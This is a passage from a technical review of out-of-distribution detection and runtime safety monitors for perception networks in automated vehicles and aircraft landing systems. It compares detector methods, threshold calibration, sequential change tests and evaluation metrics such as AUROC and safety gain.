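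x′(i, j) = Σ_k Σ_l α(k, l) x(i + k, j + l).

The weights α add up to 1, and stronger blur spreads them over a wider area. Every image in a version then received the same label, which depended on the classifier's accuracy on that version and corresponded to a response by the car:

| Classifier's accuracy on that version | Response |
|---|---|
| at least 70% | drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | limit the top speed, so that the camera has more time to collect images |
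| below 40% | hand over to a person or stop |

The 4,110 original images gave 102,750 degraded ones, 25 versions of each. Vardal and colleagues trained the monitor on 80% of these, and it assigned 92% of the rest to the right group. A monitor that always output "drive normally" would be right 60% of the time, because 15 of the 25 versions belong to that group.

The 92% probably overstates how well the monitor would work on a road. The team shuffled the degraded images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph could appear in both. The test images also had the same two effects, at the same strengths, as the training images. Vardal and colleagues call for further work with more realistic degradation.

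This kind of monitor can detect the effects its developers anticipated, even in combination, but nothing in its training would make it react to a clear image of an unlisted sign. Each additional effect also multiplies the data, so a third effect with five levels would increase the 102,750 images to more than half a million. Because the labels describe the average for a version, the monitor may reject an image that the classifier reads correctly. However, it gives developers a direct estimate of how reliable the classifier is under current conditions, which the other families do not.

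### Why a high probability does not mean familiar

The most direct approach would be to learn the distribution of the training images and flag an image with a low probability density p(x):

u(x) = −log p(x).

Generative models such as Glow can compute this density for an image. But models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to images of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, than to images like those they had trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concluded that the density alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. The paper showed that, for one simplified form of Glow, the problem would persist whatever parameter values the model learned. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the pixels rather than what the images showed.

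Part of the explanation is that the densest point of a distribution can be very untypical. For example, a bell curve in 1,000 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, is densest at its centre. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squared values that average 1 each, so it nearly always lies between 900 and 1,100, and samples almost never land near the centre. An image with smooth, unremarkable pixels can be close to such a centre. The Mahalanobis score has a similar weakness, because a feature vector exactly at a class mean has distance 0 even if no training image has features near that mean.

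The 2018 paper also reported replies to the problem. Other researchers had already detected unfamiliar inputs with generative models by using a different score or by changing how they trained the model. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) cites two later corrections. One takes into account how complex the image is. If L(x) is the length of the image after ordinary file compression, measured in the same units as the density term, the corrected score is

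u(x) = −log p(x) − L(x).

House numbers on plain backgrounds compress well, so L(x) is small and the correction lowers their score less than it lowers the score of a detailed photograph. The other correction, likelihood regret, measures how much the model's likelihood estimate for an image would rise if engineers readjusted part of the model to fit that one image. The rise should be small for a familiar image.

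These corrections show that generative models remain an option despite the failure, but a high density from a model does not by itself prove that an image is familiar.

### What a detector can learn from familiar examples

Even a better score cannot guarantee that a detector will recognise everything unfamiliar. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) studied this using PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory, which asks whether a learner with enough examples will, with high probability, get close to the best possible result. They found a condition that must hold for OOD detection to be learnable, and used it to prove that there are several kinds of setting in which no method can succeed.

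One obstacle is the Munich problem, in which the same image can come from inside or outside the domain.

The domain may also contain gaps too narrow for the training data to reveal. Suppose each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and familiar inputs occur everywhere except in one narrow gap, where all the unfamiliar inputs lie. With 1,000 training values, neighbouring values are on average 0.001 apart, so a gap 0.1 wide stands out, but one 0.0001 wide looks like any other space between two values. A few hundred thousand values would reveal the second gap, but an even narrower one would stay hidden. Enough training values will reveal any particular gap, but no fixed number is enough for every possible gap.

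Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, respond to the pessimistic results by distinguishing uniform from non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one number of examples to be enough for all the cases considered, while non-uniform learnability allows the number to depend on the case. They show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and give algorithms for the cases where learning is possible.

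Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and that their theory supports several existing methods. A developer who can restrict the possible departures from the domain may therefore be in a much better position than the theorems imply. But to work out how many images are enough, a developer would have to know something about the departures, such as the width of the gap.

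### How the methods rank

Many older test sets made detectors look better or worse than they were. Some were too easy, such as a set of plant photographs on which the best detector for a strong recent network misses only 1.2% of the images. Others contained familiar objects by mistake and so penalized detectors for correctly accepting them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 popular sets with samples from which other researchers had removed these mistaken images. The average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%, and on one set of animal and plant species it fell from 40% to 15%.

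Müller and Hein ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 16 detectors on 44 ImageNet networks. Mahalanobis++ had the lowest miss rate on 30 of them. It did worse than the original detector on only three, including ViT-B16, whose feature vectors already had regular lengths. The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of detector, since the miss rate of Mahalanobis++ ranged from 18% to 53% across the 44 networks.

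Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a much harder test from errors in ImageNet itself. A project that relabelled its 50,000 validation images had failed to assign 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each of these using a language model's description, a reverse image search and comparisons with similar classes, and a third helped settle disagreements. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because all the images come from ImageNet, a detector cannot pick out the unfamiliar ones by a difference in photographic style.

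The miss rates below come from the two studies. ViM combines the class scores with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

| Detector | Average over 44 networks (Müller and Hein) | EVA02-L network on Fi-ImageNet-1k (Rozumnyi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7% | 70.5% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 67.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 75.3% |
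| ViM | 41.9% | 68.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 65.0% |

Mahalanobis++ leads in both columns, but its advantage over maximum softmax shrinks from about 18 points to about 5. With 655 images, each figure in the last column is uncertain by up to about 4 points. The best of the 168 combinations of 21 detectors and eight classifiers still missed 64.4%. That combination paired a 6.7-billion-parameter network with a variant of Mahalanobis++ that also takes into account the image's distance from the training data as a whole.

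These results show that a low miss rate on an easy test set is weak evidence of how well a detector catches close relatives of the known classes. They do not mean that a car's detector would miss two thirds of unfamiliar signs, because the 655 images had already misled human labellers, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The images are more like a Chinese sign that looks almost like a European one than a sign in dense fog.

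Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on smaller images and found that the best family depends on both the network and the size of the shift. They grouped the unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the training data. On convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, energy and the largest class score did best on near datasets, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as distance increased. On fine-tuned vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another, scores based on redrawing the features were among the best at every distance.

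They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a network without using any unfamiliar data. Their method measures how tightly the features of each class cluster and how the classes are arranged, then produces a shortlist of detectors. It worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Developers still have to test the candidates on their own network with the departures named in the requirement.

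None of these comparisons includes disagreement among several models, box monitors or monitors trained on degraded images, so how these three methods rank against the Mahalanobis family is unknown.

### Comparing an image with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from pictures with captions. They turn an image into a vector h and a label such as "stop sign" into a vector t, and the two vectors point in similar directions if the label fits the image. Rozumnyi and colleagues measure the match as

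a(x, t) = exp(hᵀt / 0.01).

A simple detector applies softmax to an image's match scores for the known classes and flags the image if the largest probability is low. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, detectors that used only the known classes each missed at least 71.8% of the unfamiliar images, more than the best ordinary classifiers missed.

They do better with a second list of "negative" labels, which name things outside the known classes. The detector then calculates what share of the total match belongs to the known classes:

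s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / (Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t)).

It flags the image if s is low. Suppose the best known label has a similarity hᵀt of 0.30, the best negative label has 0.32, and the other labels hardly matter. The share is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, so even a small difference in similarity gives a clear result.

The choice of negative labels made a large difference. Rozumnyi and colleagues first used 5,000 words from a dictionary database, chosen to be far from the known classes. With these, the detector missed 74.6% of unfamiliar objects on average across eight vision-language models. They then had a language model name 20 close relatives of each known class, which reduced the average to 58.6%. The best single result, with both lists together, was 51.2%. The best model missed 6.0% when the detector was given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. So the models could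 tell most of the objects apart, but the detector had lacked the right names to compare them with.

No list worked best everywhere. On the set of plant photographs, the list of dictionary words missed 1.2% and the list of close relatives missed 40.4%, because plants are far from most ImageNet classes. The makers of the sign recogniser could use both kinds of label, with foreign signs as close relatives and advertisements or shop fronts as more distant objects. They have an advantage over the makers of a general classifier because they already know many of the signs their recogniser doesn't cover. But the tests concerned unknown objects, so they provide no evidence that the method would flag a familiar sign that fog has made unreadable.

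Memory requirements may also rule it out for some vehicles. The model that produced the 51.2% result has 1.9 billion parameters, which take up almost 4 GB at two bytes each.

### When the network has to find the objects first

A classifier gives one answer per image, but an object detector has to find and label every pedestrian or sign in a scene. An unfamiliarity score for the whole image may not reflect one strange object, and objects can be scored individually only if the detector finds them.

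Dario and colleagues report that researchers have proposed very few techniques for this task. They name VOS, an early method that trains the network with artificial outliers, and the later SIREN and SAFE. Researchers have also adapted some scores from image classification, mostly as baselines. The rankings from ImageNet may not carry over, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier say their results may not transfer to object detection.

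A small trial suggests that feature distance can at least be a useful starting point. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) used YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on street scenes from a driving simulator. They measured the straight-line distance between the features of a new image and those of the training data. The network's performance tended to fall as the distance grew, and unrelated images, such as pictures of animals, stood out clearly. They did not test the method on real roads, where the differences that matter may be much smaller than the difference between a street and an animal.

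None of the scores for individual objects can reveal a pedestrian that the network has missed. For traffic signs, Dario and colleagues mention a "false negative detector" by Rahman and colleagues, which is meant to find signs that the main network has overlooked. A requirement for an object detector should therefore state separately how often the monitor must flag unfamiliar objects that the network has found and how often it must detect objects that the network has missed.

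## Detecting change over many inputs and setting the alarm threshold

A single score often cannot separate a slightly hazy image from a clear one, because clear images also differ from each other. A series of scores may show the difference. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat trends within a set of inputs, as well as single odd inputs, as signs that a system has left its domain.

Suppose a detector's scores for clear images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and light haze raises the mean to 0.5. If the threshold accepts 95% of clear images, the detector flags only 13% of hazy ones. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 images. A threshold on this average with the same 5% false alarm rate flags 97% of groups of 50 hazy images. Sämann and Gross used this effect when they averaged over 50 images.

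Some faults do not show in any single image. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a camera that gets stuck and keeps sending the same image of an ordinary street scene. Similarly, only the sequence of frames reveals that a car is skidding on a slippery road.

### How SafeML works

The best-documented check on a whole window of inputs is SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed for classifiers of any kind. For a traffic-sign recogniser it works like this:

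1. Before deployment, the developers record how each feature is distributed in the training images of each class. A feature can be the brightness of a pixel or a value from inside the network.
2. On the road, the system collects a window of images. Nobody has labelled them, so the system sorts them by the classifier's own answers.
3. For each class and feature, the system measures the distance between the distribution in the window and the one in the training data.
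4. The system compares the distance with a threshold and chooses an action.

The distance compares cumulative distributions. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max_x |F_train(x) − F_window(x)|.

If 20% of the training images and 65% of the images in the window have a contrast below 0.3, D is at least 0.45. The Wasserstein distance is instead the area between the curves, so it also reflects how far the values have moved.

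*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues) extended the method to images and described three actions. If the window is close to the training data, the car accepts the classifier's answers and stores a report. If the result narrowly misses the threshold, the car collects more images or consults another source, such as its map. If the distance is very large, a driver or remote operator takes over.

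The error rate tends to rise with distance, but the distance doesn't measure it directly. On one artificial dataset in the 2020 paper, a weak classifier was right 59% of the time on average, while the accuracy estimates from five distance measures ranged from 76% to 99%. The estimates were much closer for more accurate classifiers.

### What the tests found

The first version left the window size and the threshold to the user. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) chose the window size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For a model that classified driving in a simulator as safe or dangerous, the analysis gave 91 frames, which they raised to 120, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. They then raised the threshold in small steps and counted the correct and false alarms that remained. An alarm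 was correct if the model had got every frame in the window wrong, and false if it had got 80% right. They excluded windows between these extremes, although many of them would matter on a road.

A year later, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, replaced the fixed threshold with a curve that converts the distance into an expected error rate. They fitted the curve to windows of 50 German traffic signs, some of them with artificial fog and frost, and rejected a window if its expected error rate exceeded 50%. These are the results for the Wasserstein distance:

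| Effects in the test images | Windows rejected | Rejected, but actual error rate below 50% | Missed, actual error rate above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost, as in calibration | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Two kinds of blur | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The curve also worked for blur, although it was fitted without blurred images. But each test contained only eight or nine bad windows, so the results are weak evidence for any particular detection rate. The published counts are also inconsistent. For the first test, they imply eight, nine or 12 bad windows depending on the distance measure, although the windows were the same. The definition of a false rejection is also lenient, because it treats a window as acceptable even when the classifier misreads 45% of the signs in it.

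The fixed thresholds did far worse than the curve. On fog and frost, with a limit of 40% errors and a different distance, Cramér-von Mises, the thresholds from the 2022 paper rejected nothing, so they missed all 104 bad windows. Farhad and colleagues had set those thresholds by leaving one class of sign out of the training data. After retuning, the thresholds still missed 103 bad windows. The curve missed 23 and wrongly rejected 16 good ones.

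Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) reports a further test by the German institute that helped to develop SafeML. It gives the expected error rate for ten windows from each dataset:

| Component | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifier | German signs: 0.000–0.112 | house numbers: 0.88–1.00 |
| Person detector | everyday photographs: 0.012–0.152 | city street scenes: 0.434–0.466 |

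The ranges do not overlap, but house numbers are an easy test for a traffic-sign monitor. The street scenes are closer to what a car would encounter, and all ten of those windows would have passed the 50% limit from the previous test. The institute does not report how many people the detector missed in those windows, so it is unclear whether accepting them would have been a mistake.

### What a window costs in time

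At ten images a second, a window of 100 images takes ten seconds to fill. A car at 70 km/h covers 194 m in that time.

A sliding window, which drops its oldest image whenever a new one arrives, detects large changes sooner. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between a window of n independent familiar images and a very large training set exceeds about 1.63/√n only 1% of the time. For 100 images, this limit is 0.163. If the car enters fog so dense that the feature takes values it never took before, each foggy image adds about 0.01 to the distance, and the alarm comes after 17 images, or 1.7 seconds. In a haze that would bring a full window to a distance of only 0.2, the alarm takes about 82 images. A shorter window does not help with the haze, because the limit for 20 images is about 0.36, which the haze would rarely reach.

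Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge that their traffic-sign monitor may not handle a sudden shift well in time-critical uses because of its buffer. They also assume that the driver has enough time to decide. An unlisted sign is also hard to detect with a long window, because it may be in view for only two or three seconds and hardly changes the window's distribution. For the rewritten requirement, a window check could therefore detect fog, but the car would still need a score for each sign.

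### Setting the threshold with familiar inputs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming a bell curve or any other shape. The team holds back n familiar inputs from training and scores them. For a new input x, it calculates a p-value:

p(x) = (number of held-back scores at least as high as u(x) + 1) / (n + 1).

The detector flags x if p(x) is no greater than the permitted false alarm rate. With 999 held-back inputs and a permitted rate of 1%, it flags x only if at most nine of those inputs score as high as x or higher.

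The reasoning assumes only that the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If x is familiar, its score is then as likely to rank first as 500th, so the chance that it is among the top ten is ten in 1,000. This holds for any detector, however the scores are distributed.

This 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 inputs that the team might have held back. The team has only one set, which may happen to contain too few awkward images. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), the false alarm rate varies between sets according to a Beta distribution, here Beta(10, 990). The rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets, and exceeds 1% for about 46% of them.

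A team that needs more certainty can raise the threshold, as *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes. To be 95% confident that the actual false-alarm rate is at most 1%, the detector should flag x only if at most four of the 999 score at least as high. For the sign recogniser's limit of one false alarm in 3,600 segments, the team needs about 10,800 familiar segments, or 30 hours of driving, to have the same confidence, even if the detector flags only scores higher than all of them.

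Conformal calibration does not guarantee any detection rate, and neither does the threshold that Christensen and colleagues set with held-out records. A detector that scored every image at random would meet the 1% limit but would flag only 1% of the images in fog.

### Using the order of the images

Kaur and colleagues combined conformal p-values with a score for short video clips. They trained a network on video of normal driving to recognise how a clip had been altered, for example by reversing it, shuffling its frames or playing it at double speed. The score is the network's error at this task. A clip from a stuck camera looks the same forwards and backwards, so the network cannot tell how it was altered. Two earlier detectors that judged each frame separately performed poorly on such clips.

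One alteration may miss an unusual clip by chance, so their detector tries several and multiplies the resulting p-values together. If t is the product of n p-values, Fisher's method gives the combined value

p = t · Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} (−ln t)^i / i!.

Two p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either alone. The formula requires the p-values to be independent, which is hard to achieve when they come from several versions of the same few seconds of video.

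### Accumulating evidence

A fixed window is too long for large changes and too short for small ones. Sequential tests avoid the choice by adding up evidence until it justifies an alarm. CUSUM, a classic test for detecting a change, dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of how far the scores u_t exceed an allowance k:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + u_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

In the earlier example, clear images have a mean score of 0 and hazy ones 0.5. With k = 0.25, the total keeps returning to zero in clear weather but grows by about 0.25 per image in haze. If the scores are independent, a threshold of h = 20.3 gives roughly one false alarm in ten hours of clear weather. Detecting haze then takes about eight seconds, and detecting dense fog with a mean score of 3 takes less than one second.

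Classical theory for CUSUM usually assumes that the team knows the distribution of scores both before and after the change. Newer tests do without this knowledge by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets on each new image that something has changed. Let r be the share of a fixed set of familiar scores that lie at or below the new one. Before fees, a bet of size η multiplies the money by

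1 + η(r − ½).

With η = 1, the money grows by 40% if the new score exceeds 90% of the familiar ones and shrinks by 40% if it exceeds only 10%. On familiar images r should average ½, so the gambler should gain nothing on average. But a limited set of familiar scores can shift this average slightly, and betting on the difference would make money and cause false alarms even if nothing had changed. The test therefore deducts a fee from every bet, in proportion to the size of the bet and the possible error in the set. If the fee covers the actual error, the gambler cannot expect to gain on familiar images, and by a mathematical result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 1%, the alarm sounds when the money reaches 100, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs.

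This test takes longer to detect a change after a long uneventful drive, because losing bets use up the money. If fog multiplies the money by 1.1 per image, a gambler with 1 reaches 100 after 49 images, but one with 0.01 needs 97. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured this problem in an earlier method. Its typical delay was about nine times as long when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations, which is less than seven minutes of driving at ten images a second.

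One remedy is to divide the money among many gamblers who start at different times, so that one who starts just after the fog begins has lost nothing. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods. The method also keeps the set of familiar scores fixed, because foggy images would soon look normal if the monitor added every new image's score to that set.

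Liu and colleagues proved that, under a lifetime limit on false alarms, the detection delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift. With their method, an hour of normal driving adds ln 36,000, or 10.5, to the evidence required, compared with ln 100, or 4.6, for the alarm itself. The sign recogniser is allowed one false alarm every ten hours, so it does not need a lifetime limit, and a test such as CUSUM, which controls the average time between false alarms, fits its requirement better.

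Neither kind of test identifies the image that caused the alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes finding observations that look unusual from testing whether the stream as a whole still behaves as before. A car that must ignore one misread sign needs a method that finds individual unusual observations.

### Correlated frames and slow drift

All of the guarantees above depend on exchangeable or independent inputs, and video frames are neither. Frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene. A team that calibrates on 999 consecutive frames has recorded about 100 seconds of one street in one light, and every frame from the next street may score above the threshold.

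Sequential tests are especially vulnerable because they count each frame as new evidence. Suppose a dirty lorry fills the view and every frame scores higher than 90% of the familiar ones. Even if the fee reduces the gain per frame from 40% to 36%, the gambler's money passes 100 after 15 frames, so one lorry can cause a false alarm in 1.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues' method does not solve this because it also assumes independent observations.

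One option is to calibrate on whole recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) assumes only that complete trajectories are exchangeable, so the frames within each one can be very similar. A car's developers could record the highest score from each of 99 drives and set the threshold so that at most 5% of new drives contain a false alarm. This requires more data, because a drive with 36,000 frames counts as one example. The 99 drives must also be as varied as future drives.

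Slow drift also breaks the assumption. As a lens ages or summer turns to autumn, new inputs gradually stop resembling the held-back ones, and false alarms become more frequent although the recogniser may still work well. Regular recalibration would prevent these false alarms, but it could also cause the monitor to treat a lens that is slowly becoming too cloudy to use as normal. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a betting test that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful ones. The test can also attribute an alarm to extreme inputs or to a change in the correct labels for given inputs. However, detecting a change in the labels requires correct labels, which a car does not receive on the road.

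When no proof covers the actual data, a team can still test whether the false alarm limit holds. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one fixed reference set without proving that the limit still holds, and tests it by experiment instead. Such a test supports the limit only for the period it covers.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to ignore a flag until several images in a row confirm it. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of familiar images, and the camera takes ten a second. If mistakes on successive images were independent, a persistence rule would have these effects:

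| Flags required in a row | False alarms per hour | Average delay if it flags 80% of unfamiliar images | Average delay if it flags 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 360 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.3 s | 1.4 s |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.5 s | 5.1 s |
| 5 | almost none | 1.0 s | 59 s |

With the stronger detector, waiting for three flags in a row takes less than half a second and meets the limit of one false alarm in ten hours. The weaker detector would usually miss the two-second deadline under the same rule, because a single unflagged image restarts the count.

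Requiring several flags in a row reduces false alarms much less when false flags are correlated. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of familiar images, but each false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 360 false flags an hour then come in about 36 clusters with an average length of ten images. Requiring three flags in a row removes only 19% of the clusters and leaves 29 false alarms an hour, compared with 0.04 in the table. Requiring five still leaves 24. A team should therefore choose the number of flags using recorded drives, which contain real clusters, rather than the false alarm rate per image.

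An alarm that requires three flags among the last five images can still go off when the detector misses an occasional unfamiliar image. If the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar images independently, five of them trigger this alarm 94% of the time, while a rule requiring three flags in a row would catch them only 72% of the time. Over five familiar images, the three-of-five rule raises about three times as many false alarms as the three-in-a-row rule, though both rates are tiny if the false flags are independent.

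## Verifying that the detector meets the requirement

Once the developers of the sign recogniser have chosen a detector, set its threshold and decided how many flags in a row raise an alarm, they must show that the configured detector meets the rewritten requirement: at least 97% detection for fog and for unlisted signs, and at most one false alarm in 3,600 segments. Published scores help little, because researchers usually summarise a detector in a single number that gives neither rate.

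### Why AUROC does not show compliance

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is no better than guessing. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, describes AUROC as widely used but warns that the choice of threshold is critical in real applications.

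The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) covers every threshold, but the requirement permits only those with a false alarm rate of at most 1/3,600, which occupy the first 0.028% of the horizontal axis. A detector that catches no out-of-domain inputs at the permitted thresholds and all of them at every other threshold has an AUROC of 99.97% but fails the requirement. Ranking by AUROC would put it ahead of a detector that catches 97% at the permitted thresholds and no more at higher false alarm rates, which has an AUROC of 97% and meets the requirement.

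Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, show how much the threshold matters for real detectors. They tested ODIN, which adjusts softmax confidence after slightly altering the image, and SNGP, a network designed to preserve distances between images. Both had learned from the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With each threshold set to reject 5% of familiar images, the results on three sets of unfamiliar images were:

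| | Tiny ImageNet (objects) | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, AUROC | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, missed | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP, AUROC | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SNGP, missed | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

ODIN missed half the house numbers, even though its AUROC of almost 90% would usually be considered good. The ranking of the detectors also depends on which unfamiliar images are used, since ODIN did better on the first set and SNGP did better on the other two.

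Researchers often choose a separate threshold for each set of unfamiliar images, but a car has to use one threshold for everything it encounters. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold with familiar images, or with unfamiliar ones not used in the final test, and then keeping it fixed. When they set ODIN's threshold with a separate collection of images, the detector missed only 17% of the house numbers but rejected almost 20% of familiar images.

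Another proposed metric is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds. Detectors do better on it if they leave a wide gap between their scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With a wide gap, a slightly wrong threshold causes few extra errors. But squaring all the scores changes AUTC, even though every decision stays the same if the threshold is squared too. AUTC also averages over thresholds that the car will never use. It can help a team choose a detector but can't show that the detector meets the requirement.

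### Results that change with the outliers and the model

Henriksson and colleagues compared detectors for use in cars when few structured comparisons existed. Their 2019 work had suggested that detectors perform better when attached to more accurate networks. They then extended the comparison to three detectors (maximum softmax, ODIN and OpenMax), four image networks and three sets of outliers. The link between network accuracy and detector performance held on Tiny ImageNet, was much less clear on house numbers and disappeared on images of random noise.

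ODIN's performance varied widely between networks, even on noise, which should be easy to recognise. With WRN-28, it reached an AUROC of 99.8% on noise but only 83.5% on house numbers. With VGG16, its AUROC on noise was 5.5%, far worse than guessing. The noise activated VGG16 more strongly than its training images did, so the detector rated nearly all of it as more familiar than real photographs.

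Small changes to a network also affected how well the detectors worked. Henriksson and colleagues saved each network after every tenth round of training and tested the detectors on every saved version. Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by up to 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Poor settings cannot fully explain this, because maximum softmax has no settings and varied too. The networks and detectors are old and the images tiny, so the scores are a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a modern car. The variation is still a good reason for clause 11 of the rewritten requirement, which requires the developer to recalculate the rates after any change to the recogniser.

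In the same study, Henriksson and colleagues also used a measure closer to what an operator needs. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar images in equal numbers and measured what share of the mixture the system could accept while keeping its original accuracy. A detector that rejected exactly the unfamiliar images would accept 50%. On Tiny ImageNet, most combinations accepted between 38% and 43.5%, which the researchers translate into a loss of 13% to 24% of the familiar images.

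### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, separate the benefit of a monitor from its price. Let S₀ be the average safety of the system with the model alone, S₁ its safety with the monitor added, and S* its safety with a perfect model. Let M₀ and M₁ be the average progress on the system's task without and with the monitor. Then:

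- safety gain = S₁ − S₀
- residual hazard = S* − S₁
- availability cost = M₀ − M₁.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to S* − S₀, the whole hazard of the unmonitored model.

Nobody can calculate these averages exactly for a car in traffic, so developers estimate them from labelled test data. In the simplest scheme, an input is dangerous only if the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. Residual hazard is then the same quantity as in the sign recogniser's budget. Safety gain is the share of inputs on which the monitor rejects a wrong output, and availability cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one.

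For the sign recogniser, a 97% detection rate would give a safety gain of 0.58% of all segments, a residual hazard of 0.067% and an availability cost of about 1.4%.

The simple scheme assumes that every alarm removes the danger, but the general definition drops this assumption and allows safety gain to be negative. When SMIRK's detector rejected a construction worker whom the recogniser had found, the simple scheme would have counted this as lost availability, although it reduced safety. Guerin and colleagues want developers to state such assumptions. They also stress that the results hold only for the model and domain tested, and only if the test data represent that domain.

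It is hard to assemble test segments in which each kind of departure occurs as often as it does on the road. If half the test segments contain fog but only 1.5% of road segments do, the developer cannot compare the measured residual hazard with the 0.1% budget. It is better to measure the rates for each kind of departure separately and then weight them by how often that kind occurs on the road.

Other work on driving has since used these measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses all three to evaluate a learned monitor based on fuzzy logic, and presents a safety case for a scenario with a stopped car ahead.

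### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the simple scheme to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their ODD required clear daylight, an approach within a cone from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, and aircraft angles within set limits. They discarded the 36% of training images outside this cone, which left 7,868. They trained the network on 22 runways and validated it on five others, because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set.

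They connected three monitors in series. An ODD check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone, but could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it. An input check used the same four image properties as the monitor on DLR's air taxi. Finally, a box monitor compared values from just before the network's output with the ranges recorded for correct detections.

The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 new runways. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or marked its position too loosely. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (They also report that it found only 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would mean at least 21.9% errors, so the two figures do not quite agree.)

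| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of alarms on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Input check | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Box monitor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| ODD check and input check | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% |
| ODD check and box monitor | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
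| Input check and box monitor | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

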